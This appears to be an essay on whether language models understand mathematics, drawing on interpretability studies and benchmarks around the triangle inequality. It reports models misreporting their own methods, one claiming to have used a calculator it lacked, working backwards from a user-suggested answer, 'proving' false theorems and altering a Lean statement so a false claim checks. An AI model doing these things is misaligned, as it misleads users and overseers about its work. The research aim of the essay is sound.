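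For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the trace comes from the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The team tested it by going back to the original model and replacing the Texas features with California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had memorised the sentence about Dallas as a whole. (The trace also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.)

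Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they publish are the successes. Even in those cases, it captures a small part of what the model does. If a step appears in the trace and changing it has the predicted effect, that is good evidence that the model takes the step, but the method may miss other steps that the model takes.

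### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out the exact last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5. The model has memorised this, as most people have memorised the addition table for single digits.

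Together, the two results give 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This is a sound way to add as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their method could have missed a carrying step, but the two routes are enough to produce 95 without one.

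Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the model as seemingly unaware of its own method of adding. The paper's explanation is that the model learned the two skills, adding and explaining addition, in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written, but nobody had written instructions for adding inside a neural network, so training had to shape that skill directly.

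The arithmetic in the model's explanation is correct and proves that the answer is 95, but the explanation misdescribes how the model got that answer. The same distinction applies to the triangle inequality. Squaring gets rid of the absolute value signs whatever happens inside the model. But if the model says it found the proof by thinking about squares, it is making a claim about itself, and the proof gives us no reason to believe that claim.

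This result appears to fit the earlier suggestion that models explain and act along separate pathways, but the model had been told to answer in one word. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used the written digits to reach its answer, and its explanation would have described much more accurately how it got there.

The model also uses the memorised part of the method outside written sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in many texts without a plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is its number plus 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. A person who noticed that a citation called for addition would get credit for recognising it in an unfamiliar form.

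### One general rule or many partial ones

People who add by carrying can use the same rule for numbers of any length. There is good evidence that a network can learn some kind of general rule, at least if it is small and does only one task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a tiny network on clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12, so that 55 + 71 is 13. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised these, but after about 10,000 passes through them it was almost perfect on the others.

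By then the network had turned addition into rotation. It represented a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combined two such angles with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. It then gave every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

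With only one value of k, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For 55 + 71 with k = 14, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network used five values of k and added up the scores. With k = 35, another of the five, 21 scores −0.99, which pulls its total well below the correct answer's.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on this method by removing parts of it. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. So it had learned a general rule, though only for the 113 numbers it could take as input. Training included a penalty for large parameters, which discouraged memorising. Without this penalty, the networks never switched to the general rule.

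A large language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else, and might do it differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion parameters and found that the models represent numbers on something like a set of dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, together with a straight line for size. They call this arrangement a helix, the shape traced by a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line. To add 36 and 59, the dial with ten positions starts at 6 and turns nine places to 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with 100 positions starts at 36 and turns 59 places to 95.

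To test whether the models use the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a problem with one number changed. They then replaced its internal record of that number with the record their formula predicted for the original number. This moved the model back towards the original answer nearly as well as restoring the real record. But they could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers, and they think the dials may be only one of several methods it uses.

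*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines individual neurons in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in two versions of Llama 3. Its conclusion sounds like the opposite. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Together these neurons make 158 the most likely answer, though none determines it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and say that it is neither a proper algorithm nor memorisation of the answers.

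Researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a type of partial rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer.

The two accounts are more similar than they sound. One describes a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 as a partial rule, and the other describes it as a position on the ten-place dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns play a part in addition, but as part of something more complicated. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the parts together form a rule. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. A model that applied a rule exactly would score 100%, but one that carried out a general method imprecisely could also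 get these scores.

A collection of partial rules can cover every case. For example, a hundred memorised facts about pairs of digits are enough to find the last digit of any sum. The weak part of Claude's method is the estimate, which has to be within 5 of the true sum. That is easy for two-digit numbers, but for a sum near 100,000 the error would have to be less than one part in 20,000.

Tests can easily miss such a weakness. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of 55,555 + 44,445, in which a carry passes through every digit. Fewer than one in 20,000 random five-digit sums are like that, so a test with a thousand random sums would probably include none. A model could pass that test without a rule that covers these sums.

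The same gap could affect the triangle inequality. Lengths of 36, 59 and 94 make a triangle because the two shorter sides add up to 95. A model that estimated that sum as 92 would wrongly reject this triangle, although it might correctly judge thousands of cases that aren't so close and explain the theorem flawlessly.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition after answering, whereas a reasoning model writes out its working first. That working can affect the answer, so one might hope it describes how the model reaches the answer.

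Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's explanation sometimes matches what happens inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64, its written steps included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers' trace of its internal computation showed the same step. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, the model in one case claimed to have used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

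In another case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. In the square root problem, it got the right answer whatever they suggested.

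*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading such text as an explanation misunderstands its purpose. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. This person would write whatever helped them continue. They might leave out most of their calculations and use abbreviations nobody else could read.

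A model is in a similar position, because the text is all that it carries over from one word to the next. (It stores some earlier calculations to save time, but could recompute them from the text.) Levy and colleagues therefore think of the text as the stored state of a calculation. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each is calculated from all the earlier ones, and 42, for example, is

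1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1.

The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 contains every number needed to calculate 42, but not the method for calculating it. A program could also add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it. The program would work perfectly, but anyone who assumed it was calculating with the numbers as written would be wrong.

This shows that text can be useful to a model without being a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues cite experiments showing that it often isn't one. Models have left out things that demonstrably affected their answers, and have ignored details in their own text. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but the evidence doesn't support such a general claim, since the text about the square root of 64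 seems to have been faithful. It would be safer to conclude that we can't rely on reasoning text to be a faithful explanation.

There is also some evidence that models do not write in a private code. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised the rate at which the models agreed with one another from 25% to as much as 66%. Text in a code that only the first model could read would not have had this effect. The models sometimes agreed on wrong answers, though, so an explanation can persuade other models without being right. The agreement also does not show that the text describes what the first model did.

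None of this affects whether a written proof is valid. If the model expands ‖u + v‖² correctly and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it has proved the theorem, even if the words served some other purpose in its calculations.

### How well people report their own thinking

Gangloff points out that people don't have a clear view of their own thinking either, and cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They showed that people confidently give the wrong causes for their behaviour.

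In one experiment they discussed, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution is to fix a weight to one cord and make it swing. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident, and many of them soon thought of the solution. When he asked how they had thought of it, most didn't mention the hint. One of them, a psychology professor, described a vision of monkeys swinging through trees.

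Nisbett and Wilson suggested that in such cases people work out what would plausibly have led to their behaviour and report that. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude did something very similar when it described carrying the 1.

Both people and models are sometimes right about their own reasoning. Gangloff cites experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour on simple tasks better than other models could. In other experiments, researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The model sometimes named the concept correctly, but a later study found that much of the apparent success came from a general tendency to answer yes. Gangloff concludes that models have at most partial and unreliable knowledge of what goes on inside them.

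If we held such misreports against a model's understanding of a theorem, we would have to hold them against people's too, and we don't. None of the six abilities listed for the triangle inequality involves describing one's own mental processes, and mathematicians rarely describe their own in a published proof. The UBC textbook's finished proof leaves out the failed first attempt, but we wouldn't conclude from this that its author didn't understand the theorem.

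However, an unfaithful explanation weakens the usual inference that someone who explains an idea well also uses it. Anyone who made this inference about Claude would have concluded that it carries digits when it adds, and would have expected it to add long numbers as reliably as short ones without writing out the steps. Similarly, a model might explain that squaring removes the absolute value signs but not use this when it judges whether |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| is true. To find out, we have to test it on this false inequality.

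The backwards reasoning about the cosine is stronger evidence against understanding. Suppose a model wrote an equally confident proof of whichever inequality the user suggested, true or false. Its proof of the true one would then be no evidence that the model understood it. But the model's conclusion doesn't depend on the mathematics, and that would count against it just as much if it honestly reported that it had agreed with the user.

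### Signs of understanding inside a model

Interpretability might also provide evidence that a model does understand. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding and describe what to look for inside a model at each.

**Conceptual understanding** requires a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature connects a photograph of the bridge with descriptions of it in several languages. **State-of-the-world understanding** requires a model to connect such features into facts and, in some cases, keep track of changes. One example is a network that learned Othello from transcripts of games. Researchers could read the contents of every square from the network's internal activity once they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.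 When they altered this record, the network made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

**Principled understanding**, the highest level, requires a compact mechanism that produces many facts from one principle. The main example is the network that does clock arithmetic by rotation.

If a model had all three for the triangle inequality, we might find one feature that is active for sticks, for |x + y| and for detours, links from it to facts such as the condition for equality, and a mechanism that compares the longest side with the sum of the other two for lengths of any size. Changing any of these should change the model's answers predictably. This last requirement matters because of an objection Beckmann and Queloz discuss, that an expert could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, although nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. They reply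 that the Othello network uses its record of the board to choose its moves.

The proposal gives researchers something definite to look for, but each sign covers only part of what we usually mean by understanding. The clock arithmetic network has learned a principle but can't state or explain it, or use it on a clock with twelve hours. Claude can explain carrying to a child but doesn't seem to carry when it adds. A teacher would hesitate to say that either fully understands addition.

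Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the better mechanisms don't replace the cruder ones. Towards the end of a game, the Othello network seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simple shortcuts are good enough when few squares are left. A model might likewise apply the general principle of the triangle inequality to one question and make a rough guess on the next.

A model may give good answers even if its internal mechanisms are disorderly. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed that ordinary training tends to separate related information inside a network and mix unrelated information together, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. People had bred some of the networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they found interesting, and the researchers trained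 others in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures, but changing one parameter of a bred network might open the skull's mouth, while similar changes to a trained one mostly distorted the picture. The networks were tiny and didn't handle language, so it is uncertain how far this applies to language models. If it does apply, a model could give good answers about the triangle inequality for numbers, vectors and distances without connecting the three cases internally.

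### The steps of a proof and the reasons for them

Even a model with an orderly internal record of a proof might not understand it. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) criticise the idea that understanding consists of having a world model, meaning an internal record of objects, their states and the rules by which these change. They argue that keeping track of states isn't enough for understanding, but they don't deny that AI can understand.

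Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could say that it stayed up because none of its neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that no description of the individual dominoes includes, however detailed.

They make the same argument about proofs, using Don Zagier's famous one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with

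x² + 4yz = p.

A clever rule pairs off all but one of these triples, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs them in a different way. Since the number is odd, this swap must leave at least one triple without a partner. That triple has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For example, if p is 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The swap pairs the first two, and the third gives 13 = 3² + 2².

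A system could verify all this by recording each step and confirming that it followed from the earlier ones. That doesn't require knowing why anyone would think of these triples, or that the main idea is to count the same set in two ways. Gupta and Pruthi say that for such a system the steps might as well be arbitrary, the "caprice" that Poincaré described.

One could reply that the record might also contain the purpose of each step. Gupta and Pruthi object that if we can add anything to the record, the theory can fit any result and so explains very little. This objection is fair if the purposes exist only in the theory, but it is weaker if researchers can find a purpose inside a particular model, remove it and correctly predict what happens.

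Lindsey and colleagues did something similar for poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it ended in "green". So a model that produces one word at a time can represent the end of a line before starting it and choose the earlier words to fit. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, though the method could have missed some.

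For the triangle inequality, the equivalent would be a feature for comparing squares that is active before the first line of the proof and whose removal makes the model use a different approach. Hamami and Morris presumed that NaturalProver did not plan its proof. Experiments like the one with the rabbit could test whether a current model does.

None of these studies follows a model through a proof of the triangle inequality or any other theorem. They therefore leave open why a model that writes out Euclid's proof makes AD equal to AC. It might do so because this gives BD the right length and makes two angles equal, or only because the proof usually continues that way. One obstacle to studying this is the amount of work involved. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to make sense of the traces for prompts of only tens of words, while a reasoning model may write thousands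 of words before it answers.

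## What a stronger test of understanding would ask

Tracing a model's internal computations is slow, so for some time most evidence about its understanding will have to come from asking it questions. One of the least useful is to ask for another explanation of the triangle inequality, because a system that didn't understand the theorem could probably give one too.

### How much one more answer is worth

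Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability, gives the amount by which an answer should change our minds. Let U be the hypothesis that a system understands the theorem, in whatever sense we have chosen. After the system passes a question,

new odds of U = old odds of U × P(pass | U) / P(pass | not U).

Here P(pass | U) is the probability that a system that understands would pass, and P(pass | not U) is the probability that a system that doesn't understand would pass. Nobody has measured these probabilities for the triangle inequality, so the figures below are only illustrations.

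Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system understands the theorem, and we ask it for a textbook explanation. If 95% of systems that understand would pass, and 90% of those that don't would too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a pass raises the probability that the system understands from 50% to about 51%. If another question would be passed by 90% of systems that understand and 30% of those that don't, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

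A failure on the easy question would be more informative than a pass. Systems that understand fail it 5% of the time and other systems fail it 10% of the time, so a failure halves the odds that the system understands and lowers the probability to 33%.

Three passes on questions with a ratio of 3 multiply the odds by 27, which gives a probability of about 96%. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, both among systems that understand and among systems that don't. Within each group, systems that pass one question must be no more likely than the rest to pass the next. If all three answers come from one source, such as a web page that a system has either memorised or not, the system will pass all three or none. The second and third passes then add no evidence, so the probability stays at 75%.

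The detour for a child, the squaring proof for a student and the axioms for a graduate are all common in training text, often in the same book, so a model that gives all three explanations hasn't passed three independent tests. Even if they were independent, three textbook explanations would only bring the probability that the model understands to 54%, and it would take about twenty to provide as much evidence as one good question.

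A request for an explanation is more demanding if it describes a particular misunderstanding. Suppose a pupil accepts 3, 4 and 5 as the sides of a triangle, rejects 2, 3 and 6, and accepts 2, 5 and 8. The pupil may be using the rule that the longest side must be less than twice the second longest. To help, the model has to find a rule that fits these answers and explain why it fails for 2, 5 and 8, which it can't do by repeating the usual explanation.

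*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives explanations much more credit. It defines understanding a subject as answering questions about it with a good average score and almost no ridiculous answers. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 random questions are often enough to measure the average, but checking that ridiculous answers are rare enough often takes 10,000. If a system gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% upper bound on how often it gives them is still about 0.3%. If people mark the answers at $10 each, marking 10,000 costs $100,000.

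An explanation can save much of this work if it states a procedure that covers many questions. For example, comparing the longest side with the sum of the other two is enough to tell whether any three lengths make a triangle. But Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume that the system used the procedure it describes and would apply it reliably elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 shows why we can't take this for granted. We can check it to some extent by choosing lengths for which the stated procedure and a likely shortcut could give different answers, such as 36, 59 and 94, where a rough estimate of 36 + 59 could be too low.

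### A test on the triangle inequality

The following questions are harder to answer from the usual explanations.

A stronger test could ask whether squared distance obeys the triangle inequality, to see if the system can judge whether a proposed measure is a distance. Squared distance does not obey it, because on a line the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

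A system could pass because squared distance is a standard example, or because it guesses that anything unusual fails. So we should also ask about measures that do obey the inequality. The square root of distance is one, because (√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab), which is at least a + b.

Rounding gives a less familiar pair of examples. Suppose road signs round distances to the nearest kilometre, and three towns lie at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 km along a road. The signs show 1 km between neighbouring towns but 3 km between the first and last, so the inequality fails. If the signs round up instead, the inequality always holds, because rounding up two numbers and then adding them never gives less than adding them and then rounding up.

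**Does the p-norm formula with p = 1/2 obey it?** This formula gives a vector (a, b) the length

(|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2 it is the ordinary length, and with p = 1 it is the distance on a grid of streets. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has length (1 + 1)² = 4, which is more than 2. So the answer is no.

This tests whether the system sees where a theorem needs its hypotheses, one of the abilities on Avigad's list. But many textbooks mention that p must be at least 1, so a system could simply quote the condition. As a follow-up, we can leave out the final squaring, measure (a, b) by √|a| + √|b|, and ask whether this measure obeys the triangle inequality. It does, because √|a + c| is never more than √|a| + √|c|. A system that only remembers that the inequality fails for p = 1/2 will probably get this wrong.

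**Why does the inequality reverse for time-like vectors in relativity?** If two events are t years and x light-years apart, the vector (t, x) is time-like when t is greater than |x|. A clock can then travel steadily from one event to the other, and it records √(t² − x²) years. If one twin stays at home for ten years while the other travels four light-years away in five years and comes back in another five, the traveller ages √(25 − 16) = 3 years each way. That makes six years in all, so less time passes along the detour than along the direct route.

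The minus sign under the square root is responsible. For ordinary vectors u = (a, b) and v = (c, d),

⟨u, v⟩² = ‖u‖²‖v‖² − (ad − bc)².

This is a form of the identity behind Diophantus's remark about sums of two squares, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality follows from it immediately. In relativity, ‖u‖² is a² − b² and ⟨u, v⟩ is ac − bd, and the identity becomes

⟨u, v⟩² = ‖u‖²‖v‖² + (ad − bc)².

If both vectors point forward in time, ⟨u, v⟩ is positive and therefore at least ‖u‖‖v‖. Expanding ‖u + v‖² as in the ordinary proof now gives ‖u + v‖ ≥ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖.

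A good answer shows that the system can adapt the proof. A system that can't do this might still pass by recalling the twin paradox, which popular science often covers, so we should ask which line of the ordinary proof changes. We should also avoid the phrase "reverse triangle inequality", because it often refers to ||x| − |y|| ≤ |x − y| as well.

**When are the two sides equal?** Many textbooks give the answer for two numbers (when xy ≥ 0). For three numbers, |x + y + z| equals |x| + |y| + |z| exactly when no two of the numbers have opposite signs. A plausible wrong answer is that xy and yz must both be at least 0. The numbers 3, 0 and −3 meet these conditions, but the two sides are 0 and 6.

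We can ask the same question about a grid of streets. How many street corners lie on some shortest route from (0, 0) to (3, 2)? The answer is twelve, because every street corner in the rectangle between those two points is on such a route. A system that applied the condition for ordinary distance, that the point must lie on the straight segment, would find only the two endpoints. Questions like this test whether a system can work out the condition in a new setting, though it might get twelve by recognising a familiar counting exercise.

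**Is "a straight line is the shortest path" a proof or a restatement?** It is usually a restatement, unless someone has a separate reason to believe it, such as Poincaré's stretched thread. This question tests the ability to keep track of which results depend on which.

A system could pass by calling every argument of this kind circular. To catch this, we can include an argument that looks similar but isn't circular. For example, we can define the distance between two towns as the length of the shortest road route, then argue that a route through a third town is one of the routes we compared.

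**Which step of this proof fails?** The proof claims to show that |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y|.

1. |x − y|² = x² − 2xy + y².
2. Since xy ≤ |x||y|, it follows that −2xy ≤ −2|x||y|.
3. Therefore |x − y|² ≤ |x|² − 2|x||y| + |y|² = (|x| − |y|)².
4. Taking square roots gives |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y|.

Step 2 is the first to fail, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Step 4 is also wrong, since the square root of (|x| − |y|)² is ||x| − |y||. The usual counterexample, x = 3 and y = 5, reveals only the mistake in step 4, because steps 2 and 3 happen to be true for these numbers. Step 2 fails only for numbers with opposite signs, such as 3 and −5. So a system that remembers the usual counterexample and tries it on each line will wrongly name step 4 as the first to fail.

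This question tests whether a system can find a mistake and knows what each step is for. A system that guesses has a one-in-four chance of picking the faulty step, and it may do better by looking for common sign errors. A follow-up question is what the argument proves once we correct the sign in step 2. The answer is that |x − y| is at least ||x| − |y||, the correct version for differences.

### Flawed proofs and false theorems

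Some published tests also require the system to identify the faulty step. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores telling valid proofs from invalid ones separately from identifying the first incorrect step. Identifying that step is much better evidence of understanding, because a system that can tell only that a proof is probably wrong will often misidentify the error.

Such a test should also include valid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that three ordinary ways of using models to check proofs repeatedly accepted an invalid proof, and also rejected valid ones over nonexistent gaps. The paper's own step-by-step checker accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs. It stopped at the other three because they relied on unstated conventions, a mistake a careful student might also make.

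We could also ask a model to prove the false inequality |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| without saying that it is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) did this with competition theorems altered to be plausible but false. Models were more likely to "prove" the false version when they found the original problem hard. A model that rejects this inequality may therefore still accept a false statement in a subject it knows less well.

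Requiring a proof in Lean doesn't fully solve this problem. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes models that were supposed to translate a false step into Lean but produced a valid theorem about something else. In one problem, x was a real number with 3ˣ = 5, which makes 3ˣ⁺² equal to 45, but the false step gave 51. The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepts the theorem. Similarly, a model could "prove" |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| by adding the assumption that 0 ≤ y ≤ x, which makes the inequality true. Someone therefore has to run the checker and also read the Lean statement to confirm that it matches the original claim.

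### Tests made for students

Teachers have the same problem with students who recite proofs. Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) addressed it in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*. Their model includes the abilities that came up with Heron's problem, such as justifying a claim and using a proof's method elsewhere. It also covers explaining the logical role of a statement, summarising the proof and illustrating it with an example, as the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) shows.

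Explaining the theorem in several ways mostly shows that a model can summarise. The questions about relativity and the flawed proof test whether it can use a method and justify a claim. At Edinburgh, third-year analysis students scored about 75% on multiple-choice questions of these kinds, so we shouldn't expect perfection from a model either.

Mejía-Ramos and colleagues also noticed that students could match symbols to answer one of their questions, which was about the choice of a number M in a proof. They suggested giving the student a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail.

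The short proof of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows the same kind of question. What happens if we replace q by 1? The proof still begins with a true statement, that ‖u − v‖² is at least 0, but this now gives only

⟨u, v⟩ ≤ (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/2.

For u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), the inner product is 6, the new bound is 14.5 and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 10. Every step of the argument is still true, but it no longer proves the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A system that has only learned that q is "the right choice" may not be able to explain why.

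A few questions may be enough to test whether a student understands a proof. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had judges compare pairs of students' proof summaries, and argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduates has a single dimension. If so, a student who is good at one kind of question will tend to be good at the others. Some models could define a haiku but not write one, so we can't assume the same of models.

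Tests made for people also leave out what everyone knows. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) gives the example of a chemistry exam, which wouldn't include a question about whether you can pour liquid from a test tube into a beaker. An examiner would likewise never ask whether pausing halfway makes a walk shorter. We would learn nothing from a person's answer, but such questions are easy to write and worth including in a test for a machine.

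### Tests made for machines

*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterMath, a test built from 1,216 statements in university textbooks. A model had to judge whether each statement was true, and the researchers also looked at the examples it gave in support. They scored the judgements out of 100, balancing true and false statements so that a model can't score well by always answering "true".

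| Model | Score for judgements | Examples that fully matched the textbook's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 19.7% |
| o1-preview | 60.1 | 39.8% |

The two models scored about the same on judgements, but o1-preview's examples matched the textbook's about twice as often. Asking for an example therefore reveals a difference that judgements alone don't. A correct example can differ from the textbook's, though. To show that squared distance breaks the triangle inequality, 0, 3 and 4 work as well as 0, 1 and 2, because 16 is more than 9 + 1. A program can check any three numbers a model suggests, so an answer to this question doesn't have to match the textbook's.

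These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In July 2026, a model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, want one test for people and machines, with questions about what is the case, why it is, and what would happen if things were different. They think an agent can understand something to a lesser degree if it can answer the first two kinds but not the third. For the triangle inequality, nearly all the familiar explanations answer "what" or "why", while squaring the distance or changing a sign is a "what if". The paper is a proposal and doesn't report results for any model. In late 2025 one of its authors, the philosopher Henk de Regt, was still exploring how to build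 such a common measure, according to Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

The same paper criticises a test based on teaching. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a machine understands a theory if it can teach a person to understand it. In their test, a referee questions the machine and its student separately, and the machine passes if the referee can't find a difference in quality between their explanations. Barman, Caron and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would rather test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions, and test the teacher separately.

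This is a sensible way to test whether a model's explanation for a child is good. But the separate test of the teacher is essential, because a child's score can also improve after reading a book.

Chen and colleagues offer a procedure for judging claims about understanding instead of a set of questions. The evaluator first specifies the system, then what it is supposed to understand, and then which account of understanding is being used. The evaluator then checks whether the evidence fits the claim, and narrows the claim if it doesn't. For example, "GPT-4o doesn't understand the triangle inequality" might become "GPT-4o, when it has to answer with a single number, can't reliably find the third side of a triangle". One wrong answer doesn't establish even this narrower claim, but it is clear what further questions would settle it.

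On an account of understanding based on abilities, answering test questions well can be part of understanding, but on an account based on internal representations, it is only indirect evidence of understanding, however good the test.

### What questions can't settle

Any published question, including the ones above, can end up in a model's training text. Barman, Caron and colleagues recommend keeping the answers off the internet, but that makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In terms of Bayes' rule, training a model on a question raises the chance that it passes without understanding, so the ratio falls towards 1.

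A stronger test would use new variants of a problem, which are easy to generate for rounding rules, and require several correct answers about the same idea. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) does this for 16 concepts, such as "above and below", using puzzles with coloured grids. The best open model it tested solved 63% of the puzzles. The share of puzzles solved fell steadily as models had to get more test cases right, which suggests that they often failed to apply a rule consistently.

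No number of variants rules out every deviant rule. If a quus-like rule agrees with the triangle inequality on everything we ask, both predict the same answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and we can favour one over the other only because of our prior opinion. We usually have good reason to think the odd rule unlikely. But a system may also have an ordinary weakness that random questions rarely reach, such as making errors on sums in which a carry passes through every digit.

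For some people the ratio is 1 for every possible question, because they think no answer can be evidence of understanding. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot that passes every benchmark but has no inner experience. The chatbot understands if understanding is a matter of performance. But if understanding requires experience, a model's perfect answers can't be evidence that it understands, since the chatbot would give the same ones. Searle would say much the same about a computer that only runs a program. Better questions can't change these views, but they can settle many disagreements among people who accept behaviour as evidence.

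### Combining answers with internal evidence

When we talk to another person, we assume their mind works roughly like ours. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) argues that we can't assume this of models, and that we may therefore have to look inside them as well as test their behaviour.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could add. Suppose a model has passed three questions, but all its answers may come from one memorised page, so the probability that it understands is still 75%. Researchers then find a mechanism in the model that compares the longest side with the sum of the other two, and show that changing it changes the answers as they predicted. If, again only for illustration, they would find this in 80% of models that understand and 20% of those that don't, the ratio is 4, and the probability rises to about 92%. Memorising the page wouldn't make such a mechanism more likely,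 so this evidence is independent in a way that a fourth explanation would not be.

Neither good performance nor the right internal representation is enough evidence alone. Chen and colleagues mention a system that predicted taxi routes well even though its implied map contained impossible streets. They also point out that we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapplied it, even if researchers found the law encoded in their brain.

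Evidence from inside a model can also suggest which questions to ask it. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds partly by estimating, which gave them a reason to try sums where a small error in the estimate would matter. A random set of questions might not have included such sums.

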